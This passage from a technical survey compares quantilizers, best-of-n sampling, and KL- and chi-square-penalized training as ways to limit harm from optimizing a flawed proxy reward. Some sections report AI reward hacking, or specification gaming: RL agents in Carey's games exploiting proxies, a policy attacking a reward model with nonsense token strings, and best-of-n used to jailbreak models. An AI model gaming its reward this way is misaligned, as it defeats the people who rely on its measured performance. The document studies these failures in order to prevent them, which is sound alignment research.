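The quantilizer with $t=2$ earns more proxy reward than the KL-penalized assistant and has less than half the worst-case harm. With $t=4.5$, the quantilizer has the same worst-case harm as the assistant and earns about a third more proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the staff is 0.84 nats, more than four times the assistant's 0.197. If we know only the mean harm, this extra divergence does not change the worst case.

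### The two theorems

The first theorem is the earlier bound for capped policies, applied to the quantilizer. Since $q_t(a)\le t\,p(a)$ and no cost is negative, $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[c]\le t\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]\le t\kappa$. The proxy reward does not appear in this calculation, so the bound holds however badly people chose the reward. (Someone who knows how harm is distributed under the reference can use the tighter CVaR bound given earlier.)

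The second theorem explains why one would pick the quantilizer in particular. Let $q$ be any other policy within the cap. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting $M$ from every reward leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r]=\sum_a\big(q_t(a)-q(a)\big)\big(r(a)-M\big).$$

The quantilizer uses every action scoring above $M$ as often as the cap allows, so neither bracket is negative for those actions. It never uses an action scoring below $M$, so neither bracket is positive there. For actions scoring exactly $M$, the second bracket is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so $q$ cannot earn more proxy reward than the quantilizer.

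Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, measures reward and harm on one scale and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value of reward minus harm. A quantilizer guarantees at least $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[r]-t\kappa$. For any other policy with the same largest likelihood ratio, some hidden cost consistent with the reference's record reduces the value to that bound or lower.

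On this reading, $t$ should rise only as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra possible harm. Suppose the company knows that hidden harm from its staff averages 0.1 points per ticket. The guaranteed total is then 0.36 points for the staff and peaks at 0.82 for the quantilizer with $t\approx2.27$, which keeps everything the staff do except hand-offs. Beyond that point, raising $t$ replaces fixes with brush-offs, and each unit of $t$ adds 0.02 points of reward but 0.1 points of possible harm. The guaranteed total drops to 0.64 at $t=4.5$ and to −3 for the pure maximizer.

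If actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles, the policy must randomize for the guarantee to hold. The reference gives each exact action probability zero, so a policy that always picks one action has an infinite ratio and no guarantee. Carey points out that this applies to any algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and closeness to the demonstrations, however heavily its designer weights closeness.

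### Best-of-n as a capped policy

Best-of-n draws $n$ answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It is already common with language models, and its likelihood ratio to the reference is at most $n$. The kept answer can be in a set $A$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is, which has probability at most $n\,p(A)$.

To see the whole distribution, replace each answer by its rank $u$, the share of the reference's answers that score no higher. If no single answer has much probability, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. The best of $n$ draws ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $n\,u^{n-1}$, and since the reference's density is 1, this is also the likelihood ratio. It rises from 0 for the worst answer to $n$ for the best. The two divergences follow:

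$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

$$\chi^2=\int_0^1\big(n u^{n-1}\big)^2du-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

For $n=10$, best-of-n has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 4.26 from the reference. A quantilizer with $t=10$ is further from the reference, at 2.30 nats and 9, but its answers score higher on the proxy. Its answer outscores a random answer from the reference 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to reach 95%.

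Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL formula, which researchers used to quote as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ does. They also show that the formula overstates the true value by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the reference's most likely answer. The error is therefore negligible when every answer is very improbable, as with long texts, provided $n$ is not too large, but it can be considerable when there are few possible answers. With the support desk's three actions, the KL divergence of best-of-10 from the staff is 0.93 nats, while the formula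 gives 1.40.

None of this affects the cap on likelihood ratios. If the reference policy causes a disaster in one of every million tickets and the proxy reward ranks that disaster above everything else, best-of-10 causes it in about one of every 100,000. A KL limit of 1.40 nats alone would allow it in 13% of tickets.

The protection weakens as $n$ rises. With enough draws, even a rare failure is likely to turn up, and a cap of 10,000 does little to prevent it. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers use best-of-n to jailbreak models, or get them to break their safety rules.

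### Sampling costs and training

Picking an action from the top $1/t$ by sampling takes about $t$ draws. This provides $\log_2 t$ bits of selection, so a thousand draws provide about ten bits. Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that using so much computation for such a small gain probably cannot compete with training a bigger model for longer. A developer could avoid repeating the sampling for every action by training a second model to imitate the filtered answers. But the second model would only approximate the quantilizer, and its likelihood ratios on rare actions could be anything.

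LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the idea, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI likes the idea but says how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal, outlines one route. The exponential weighting in KL-penalized training has no ceiling if the reward has none. Kolb would replace it with a smooth step that is near 0 below a chosen reward threshold and near 1 above it. The exact solution is then

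$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)\,s(a)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p[s],$$

where $s(a)$ is the height of the step at that action's reward. Since $s$ never exceeds 1, no ratio exceeds $1/Z$. So a KL penalty can produce a capped policy, provided the reward levels off. In practice this means giving no extra credit above the threshold.

Kolb identifies a difficulty when outcomes depend partly on luck, because a policy then cannot choose a whole course of events from among the reference's best. Trying to do so step by step can make the policy seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others. The project is a plan and has no results yet.

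### Hidden benefits

So far we have assumed that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey drops this assumption, letting an action's hidden effect be positive or negative, and supposes we know only that the reference's average hidden effect is at least $-\kappa$. The policy with the best guaranteed total then depends on how large the effects can be in each direction.

| Possible hidden effects | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed total |
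|---|---|---|
| Costs only | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[r]-t\kappa$ |
| Costs of any size, benefits up to $b$ | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[r]-t\kappa-(t-1)b$ |
| Costs up to $M$, benefits of any size | Maximizer or reference, whichever is higher | $\max r-M$ or $\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\kappa$ |
| Costs and benefits of any size | Reference | $\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\kappa$ |

The second row shows that even small hidden benefits can greatly weaken the guarantee. With $\kappa=0.02$ and $t=10$, an ordinary ticket might carry an unrecorded benefit of up to 0.1 points, perhaps because customers like talking to a person. The staff's average of −0.02 could then consist of benefits of 0.1 on nearly every ticket and harms averaging 0.12. A quantilizer could multiply the harms by ten while keeping no more than the ordinary benefit. Its worst-case hidden loss is therefore 1.1 points per ticket, compared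 with 0.2 without the benefits.

In the third row, losses are limited but benefits are not. Suppose no ticket can do more than one point of harm. The pure maximizer earns 2 points, so it guarantees a total of at least 1. The quantilizer with $t=4.5$ guarantees only 0.09 because it never passes a customer on, and in the worst case all the hidden benefits are in hand-offs and everything else does the full point of harm. The staff guarantee 0.44. If the worst possible harm is small enough to accept on every ticket, the company might as well maximize, but few people would say that about the harms that worry them.

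When effects have no limit in either direction, even a cap of 1.01 does not limit how much harm a policy can do. Any policy that differs from the reference takes some action more often and some other action less often. If the first action is enormously harmful and the second enormously beneficial, in proportions that leave the reference's average unchanged, the policy's total can be arbitrarily bad. A known variance would rule this construction out, which counts in favour of chi-square. Taylor knew of the problem, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value, since large effects then cancel in the average.

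The case for the cap is strongest for limited tasks where the reference's hidden benefits are small or where losing them would not matter much. Resetting a customer's password is probably such a task, but running a hospital probably isn't, because hospital staff do a great deal of good that no one scores.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that departed from the real objective.

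- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finishing line as soon as possible. The proxy rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep moving forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The real objective subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely.

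The demonstrations were 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball, all played by people. For each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the runs with the highest proxy reward. The share of runs kept varied by quantilizer, from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy reward.

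In all three games, the reinforcement learning agent scored well on the proxy and badly on the real objective. In Mountain Car, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and in Hopper, the robot leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learning agent in every game, but only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation. The other quantilizers in Hopper hardly improved on imitation, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

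In theory, quantilizers should have done best in Video Pinball, the only environment that satisfies the assumption that hidden effects are purely harmful. They did best in Hopper instead, probably because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so filtering by the proxy selected good runs.

The experiments used small networks from 2019, and the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. Carey notes that the guarantee can break when working from samples or when approximating the quantilizer with a trained network. The experiments are better evidence about imitating filtered demonstrations than about the theorem, because none of these networks exactly followed the policy that the theorem covers.

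### Deriving the cap from a generalization bound

Someone still has to choose $t$. In a January 2023 post on LessWrong, Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating it from how well the proxy has been tested. His method starts with a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. One can get such a bound by holding back some examples from training and measuring the model's error on them.

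Gillen replaces the single proxy score with a learned probability distribution $\phi$ over what each action is really worth. Suppose tests show that under the reference the model's average surprise at the true value $v(a)$ is at most $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[-\ln\phi(v(a)\mid a)\big]\le B.$$

Add a constant $C$ so that the surprise is never negative, and it qualifies as a hidden cost. By the first theorem, a policy within a cap of $t$ then satisfies

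$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[-\ln\phi(v(a)\mid a)\big]+C\;\le\;t\,(B+C).$$

As $t$ rises, more value functions satisfy this inequality, including some under which the policy does badly. Gillen picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. A more reliable model of value has a smaller $B$ and so allows a larger $t$. In Gillen's toy examples, the best policy often looked like a quantilizer, but sometimes it also dropped the very highest-scoring actions because their value estimates were too noisy to use.

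One objection is that almost any way of restraining a policy, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. The derivation therefore favours the cap only if Gillen's worst-case problem is the one people face. A second objection is that developers can always get a little more performance by raising $t$ a little, and may discover only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen thought a calculated $t$ would be slightly harder to tamper with than one set by hand.

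The bounds can also be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose actual error is about 1.8%, and the toy examples used an invented bound. Looseness matters here because the cap multiplies it.

A more basic difficulty is that measuring $B$ requires someone to know the true value of the held-out examples. If the raters overlook a harm, their ratings will omit it, and the test will show that $\phi$ is accurate even though it is wrong about that harm. The proposal works well for harms that raters recognize but designers forgot to write down, but for harms that nobody recognizes, we still have to trust the reference.

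A capped policy might also hand its work to something without a cap, for example by writing and launching a program that maximizes the proxy. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference rarely does. With $t=10$, if the staff do something once in a million tickets, the policy does it at most once in 100,000. This argument works well for a support desk, but less well if the reference is a group of software engineers, who often write optimization programs.

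### Certifying the reference

All of the guarantees above are multiples of $\kappa$, so they are only as good as the evidence for $\kappa$. Suppose the reference causes a certain harm with probability $\varepsilon$ per trial, and a record of $n$ independent trials contains no case of it. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Values of $\varepsilon$ that make this less than 5% are ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

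$$\varepsilon\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

The cap then multiplies this limit by $t$, so the upper limit on the optimized policy's probability of disaster is $3t/n$. To show that a policy with a cap of 10 causes some disaster less than once in a million tickets, the company needs 30 million harmless tickets handled by its staff. With a cap of 100, it needs 300 million. If a task takes many steps and the cap applies to each one separately, the permitted ratios multiply across steps.

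Testing the optimized policy directly would need only $3/n$, which is $t$ times fewer trials for the same assurance. The cap has other advantages. The staff's record may already exist, while every test of a new policy risks causing the disaster it is meant to detect. The same record also covers every policy within the cap, so the company need not start counting again each time it retrains with a different reward. (Conformal policy control, a more recent method, uses data from the trusted policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it.)

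A record with no harmful tickets limits how often harm occurs, but the theorem requires the average harm per ticket. If a ticket can do at most $M$ units of harm, 10,000 harmless tickets show only that the average is below about $0.0003M$. With $M$ at 20,000 units, as in the earlier example, that is 6 units per ticket, and a cap of 10 gives a bound of 60. The earlier bound of 0.2 assumed an average of 0.02. So the cap avoids any assumption about the largest possible harm only when the average is established some other way.

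We have such a source for human behaviour, though an informal one. People have handled far more than 30 million customer complaints, and if ordinary handling did enormous damage on average, someone would probably have noticed it, even without knowing the cause. This argument covers what people have done, in roughly the conditions in which they did it. It gives much less support to a reference used for a few months.

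## The case for a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty aims at one particular policy, and if training reaches it, the other policies in the KL ball don't matter, even though a ball with a radius of 2.30 nats includes one that causes a disaster 20% of the time when the reference causes it one time in a million. When the proxy reward is bounded, the target policy's likelihood ratio to the reference is also capped. Another argument for the penalty is that reward models seem, at least on ordinary text, to make the kind of errors that KL handles well.

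### The policy that the penalty selects

The support example relied on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$. To see why, define

$$q_\beta(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=\beta\ln\frac{q_\beta(a)}{p(a)}+\beta\ln Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in the training objective, then for any policy $q$

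$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $q=q_\beta$. So $q_\beta$ is the unique optimum.

Its likelihood ratio is $e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$. Since $Z$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, it cannot be smaller than the lowest value of $e^{r/\beta}$, and therefore

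$$\frac{q_\beta(a)}{p(a)}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\beta}\right).$$

At the support desk, where rewards run from 0 to 2 and $\beta\approx0.91$, this gives a cap of 9. The actual largest ratio is 4.5, because $Z$ is 2. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the cap is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

A cap of 22,000 is much looser than the quantilizer's 10, but the developer knows it before training starts, and the bound on average harm, $22{,}000\,\kappa$, assumes nothing about the reference's harm beyond its mean. If the reference causes a disaster once in a billion tickets, the trained policy can cause it at most about once in 45,000. For a one-in-a-million disaster the limit is 2.2%, which few people would accept. Halving $\beta$ squares the cap, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 raises it to about 485 million.

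Reward models usually have no maximum score, so a developer who wants this cap has to impose it. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1, but that clipping can itself distort the goal. In their example, a stock-trading agent is rewarded for profit, and clipping gives it the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### The optimum and its neighbours

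The cap applies only to the exact optimum, not to other policies at the same KL divergence from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimum is never more than about 6.7 nats from the reference. If the reference causes a disaster with probability one in a billion, the optimum causes it at most 0.0022% of the time, but some other policies within 6.7 nats cause it 35% of the time.

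Real training stops short of the optimum, $q_\beta$. By the identity above, a policy whose objective is $\delta$ below the best possible value is $\delta/\beta$ nats from $q_\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a shortfall of 0.01 points leaves the policy 0.1 nats away. If the optimum causes a disaster 0.0022% of the time, some policies within 0.1 nats of it cause the disaster 1.8% of the time, about 800 times as often.

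A defender of the KL penalty can reply that training errors are not especially likely to make disastrous actions more probable. The optimal policy already reflects any reward the proxy gives a disastrous action, so training would raise that action's probability further only by accident. This is a reasonable expectation about training, but it does not follow from the size of the KL divergence.

### How fast the reward can rise

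KL also gives a guarantee for every policy in the ball if the reward has light enough tails. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if $\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s(r-\mathbb{E}_p[r])}]\le s^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $s$, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Putting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

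$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}{s}+\frac{s\,\sigma^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every } s>0,$$

and the best choice of $s$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) uses this square-root bound to explain a pattern that earlier experiments found in both RLHF and best-of-n. With $\sigma=1$, a policy 2 nats from the reference can gain at most 2 points, and a policy 8 nats away can gain at most 4. Mroueh's 2024 version stresses that no training algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the reward's tails under the reference. If those tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma), the bound includes an additional term proportional to the KL divergence.

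The same bound limits how much of a gain can be fake. Write the proxy reward as $r=v+x$, where $v$ is the true reward and $x$ is the proxy's error. If the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter $\sigma_x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[v]-\mathbb{E}_p[v]\;\ge\;\big(\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]\big)-\sigma_x\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 1.5 points at a distance of 2 nats, and $\sigma_x=0.5$. The error can account for at most 1 point of the gain, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. This holds for every policy at that distance, whether or not the error is related to the true reward.

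The guarantee can disappear as training continues, because the allowance for error keeps growing. Mroueh also derives a ceiling on the true gain for a proxy that overestimates more and more as the policy moves away from the reference. This ceiling is the square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. If both terms use the same divergence $k$, with $\sigma=1$ and a coefficient of 0.25 on the subtracted term, the ceiling is $\sqrt{2k}-0.25k$. It peaks at 2 points when $k$ is 8 nats and falls to zero at 32 nats. Experiments with RLHF show a similar rise and fall in the true reward.

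### An adversary who changes the reward

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, offer a different justification. Imagine that once the developer has chosen a policy, an adversary subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward for each action. The amounts may be negative, so the adversary can also add reward, and they must satisfy

$$\sum_a p(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1.$$

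The lowest average reward that the adversary can inflict on a policy $q$ is exactly $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, the penalized objective. Maximizing that objective therefore means choosing the policy that does best against this adversary. The most damaging choice is $\Delta(a)=\beta\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$, which takes most from the actions that the policy has increased most. For the support assistant it looks like this:

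| Action | Proxy reward | Adversary's change | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a human | 0 | +0.63 | 0.63 |
| Fix the problem | 1 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| Brush off | 2 | −1.37 | 0.63 |

Every action ends up with the same reward, so the assistant could not do better by changing how often it takes each one. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition and use it to check that a policy is optimal. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 5 points while avoiding water, which loses it 1 point. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for stepping towards the water.

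This argument gives KL its own version of Taylor's theorem about quantilizers. Let $c$ be a hidden effect that may be harmful or beneficial, and suppose all we know is that $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{c/\beta}]\le K$. The worst total for a policy $q$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-\beta\ln K,$$

and $q_\beta$ has the highest guaranteed total of any policy. Someone who knows the mean of a purely harmful cost should use a quantilizer, and someone who knows an exponential moment should use a KL penalty. KL has an advantage here, because the guarantee allows for hidden benefits, which badly weaken the one for quantilizers.

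But the adversary cannot make rare actions very harmful. With $\beta\approx0.91$ and $K=2$, an action that the reference takes once in a million tickets can do at most 13.2 points of harm, and one that it takes once in a billion at most 19.5. The assumption used for the cap, a mean harm of 0.02 per ticket, would allow a one-in-a-million action to do 20,000 points of harm. A KL penalty is therefore a good defence against many moderate mistakes in the reward, but it protects against a rare catastrophe only if we already know that the catastrophe isn't very large.

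### When the error is heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when the proxy reward has no maximum and a heavy tail. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their construction begins with a number $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the reference's probability of a reward above $t$. Scale up all such outcomes evenly until their total probability is $c/t$, and scale down everything else to make room. Each of these outcomes is worth more than $t$, so together they add more than $c$ to the average. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

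$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_t}.$$

If the tail is heavy, $\ln(1/\varepsilon_t)$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises. The average reward remains at least $c$ higher, however large we choose $c$.

The earlier Pareto example was this construction with $c=10$. The table repeats it for three tails, and the average reward rises by at least about 10 in every cell.

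| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the tail is $1/x^2$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 | 10.0 |

An exponential tail (last column) is just light enough to keep the KL divergence from vanishing. In the middle column, the KL divergence still vanishes, even though the tail falls faster than any power of $x$.

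To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues reweight whole answers and then work out the token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. The divergence between two distributions over answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, so if the total is tiny, the average per token is too.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence leaves it almost unchanged. As the divergence goes to zero, some policies therefore have proxy rewards that grow without limit while their true reward returns to the reference's level. This part of the argument holds even if the error and the true reward are dependent. A smaller learning rate or a larger $\beta$ does not help in principle, because with a heavy-tailed proxy $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and the penalized objective has no maximum.

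### When the error is light-tailed

The same paper has an encouraging result. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the penalized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ goes to zero, however noisy the proxy is.

Independence makes this easy to see. The weight $e^{(v+x)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{v/\beta}$ times $e^{x/\beta}$, so training shifts the true reward exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. If $v$ and $x$ are both normal with standard deviation 1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises each of them by 10. Half of the proxy's gain of 20 points is real. The error wastes KL, since the policy ends up 100 nats from the reference instead of 50, but it does no other damage. (The tails have to fall faster than every exponential for this to work at all values of $\beta$. With a tail like $e^{-x}$,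 the optimum stops existing once $\beta$ is 1 or less.)

Kwa and colleagues find the same split between heavy and light tails without KL, by keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the error is independent of it. If the error is also standard normal, answers scoring above 10 have an average true reward slightly over 5. If the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is instead $1/x^2$, answers scoring above 1,000 have an average true reward of about 0.002. In that case a huge score almost always comes from a huge error, so it is practically no evidence about the true reward.

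A quantilizer keeps only the highest-scoring answers, so with heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer with a very large $t$ also produces no real improvement. Its cap still limits hidden harm, which a KL penalty would not do here, but the failure to improve is caused by the proxy, not by KL.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the encouraging result. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they think this explains why earlier experiments found over-optimization even though reward models look light-tailed. They also show that an error with light tails and an average of zero at every level of true reward is not enough. Let the true reward be standard normal, and let the proxy be exact except on middling answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers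 with lucky errors, so the true reward levels off. (The paper puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, because a high threshold still favours the better of the middling answers.)

Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make things much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form. The true reward is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. In the simplest version, answers with proxy scores above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.01, and raising the threshold pushes that average towards zero, its lowest possible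 value.

The result for normal distributions is more reassuring. If the true reward varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the true reward, however the reward and the error are correlated.

The earlier lower bound on the true gain requires only that the error be sub-Gaussian, so it holds even without independence. It is weaker than the theorem because it no longer guarantees a gain once the allowance for error exceeds the proxy's gain, but a developer can use it at modest distances from the reference. One commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post on this research, therefore went too far in concluding that without independence we can predict effectively nothing.

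### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, have heavy-tailed errors. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots. They also used the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a power-law tail falls. Its estimates should settle to a steady value if the tail follows a power law.

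- The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal.
- Starling's scores on Llama's texts also looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimate never settled.
- Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.24, but Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.026 points on average. At the same divergence, a policy could instead draw every response from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own. The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues conclude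 that the rewards are consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too but doesn't prove it.

Later evidence on ordinary text supports the same conclusion. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails of the scores closely match a truncated normal distribution.

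These measurements are less reliable than they look. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores instead of rewards and found several ways such estimates can go wrong. The paper estimates the tail index, which is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with a maximum. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Four models' toxicity probabilities gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the result came from squeezing the scores between 0 and 1. After Zhou undid that, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.

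Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way. The formula Zhou uses gives a margin of error of about ±0.16 for an index estimated from the top 1% of 16,000 texts. A tail that falls like $1/x^{10}$ has an index of 0.1, so it could easily be mistaken for a light tail, yet it is heavy enough to make the KL guarantee worthless. Even an exact index would not settle the question, because the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ has an index of zero and still allows the construction in the table above.

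A reward's tail also depends on which policy writes the texts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* agrees that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In one of its experiments, though, a small model trained with a KL penalty learned to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense as text. The reward's upper tail became heavier than a normal distribution's. The reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model not used in training rose and then fell.

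A second experiment artificially made the tail heavy by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their order and sign. The independent score again rose and then collapsed during KL-penalized training. This test is harder to interpret because $\beta$ stayed at 1 while the largest rewards grew, so the penalty also became weaker relative to the reward.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the reward distribution separately for each prompt and adjusts how it chooses among sampled answers. It favours exponential reweighting, the rule that a KL penalty produces, when high scores are rare, and a more cautious rule when many answers score near the maximum, which the paper calls a "heavy tail". The results support KL for some prompts, but the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the results have no bearing on whether unbounded rewards are heavy-tailed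 in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues.

### Which policy training reaches

The catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. To produce the result in the last row of the table with a $1/x^2$ tail, a policy has to favour outcomes that the reference produces once in $10^{12}$ answers. A training run that sampled a billion answers from the reference would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one such outcome. Training would have to reach these outcomes gradually, through more common answers that already earn high reward. The token attack suggests that such a path can exist.

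Kwa and colleagues also caution that the policies with vanishing KL divergence are only one family among those with very high proxy reward, and that the training dynamics determine which family is reached. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow as well.

Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence to a fixed target, as the first RLHF work on language models did. They consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large an error it exploits. With KL fixed, the policy can keep raising the proxy reward by exploiting larger errors, but to stay at the target it must exploit them less often or give worse normal answers. Once nearly all of the proxy reward comes from errors, worse normal answers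 barely lower it. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect the true reward to end up near zero, but their argument is informal and they do not test it.

Another risky design passes the average proxy reward through a function that levels off. Once the average is high enough, only reducing the KL divergence can improve the objective, and this favours the catastrophic policies. Limiting each individual reward avoids this because a rare answer then can't raise the average much.

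The KL penalty seems to help in ordinary training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without it. With a standard reward model, the policy trained with the penalty performed much better. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that it would no longer overrate unfamiliar answers, the policy trained without the penalty did better.

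## The case for chi-square divergence

Chi-square divergence restricts rare actions more than KL divergence does but less than a likelihood-ratio cap does. A trainer can penalize it with the same gradient methods that RLHF already uses. The KL-penalized support assistant earns an average proxy reward of 0.81. Many other policies earn the same average, and the table shows the one closest to the human staff by each measure.

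| Measure of closeness | Pass on | Fix | Brush off | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
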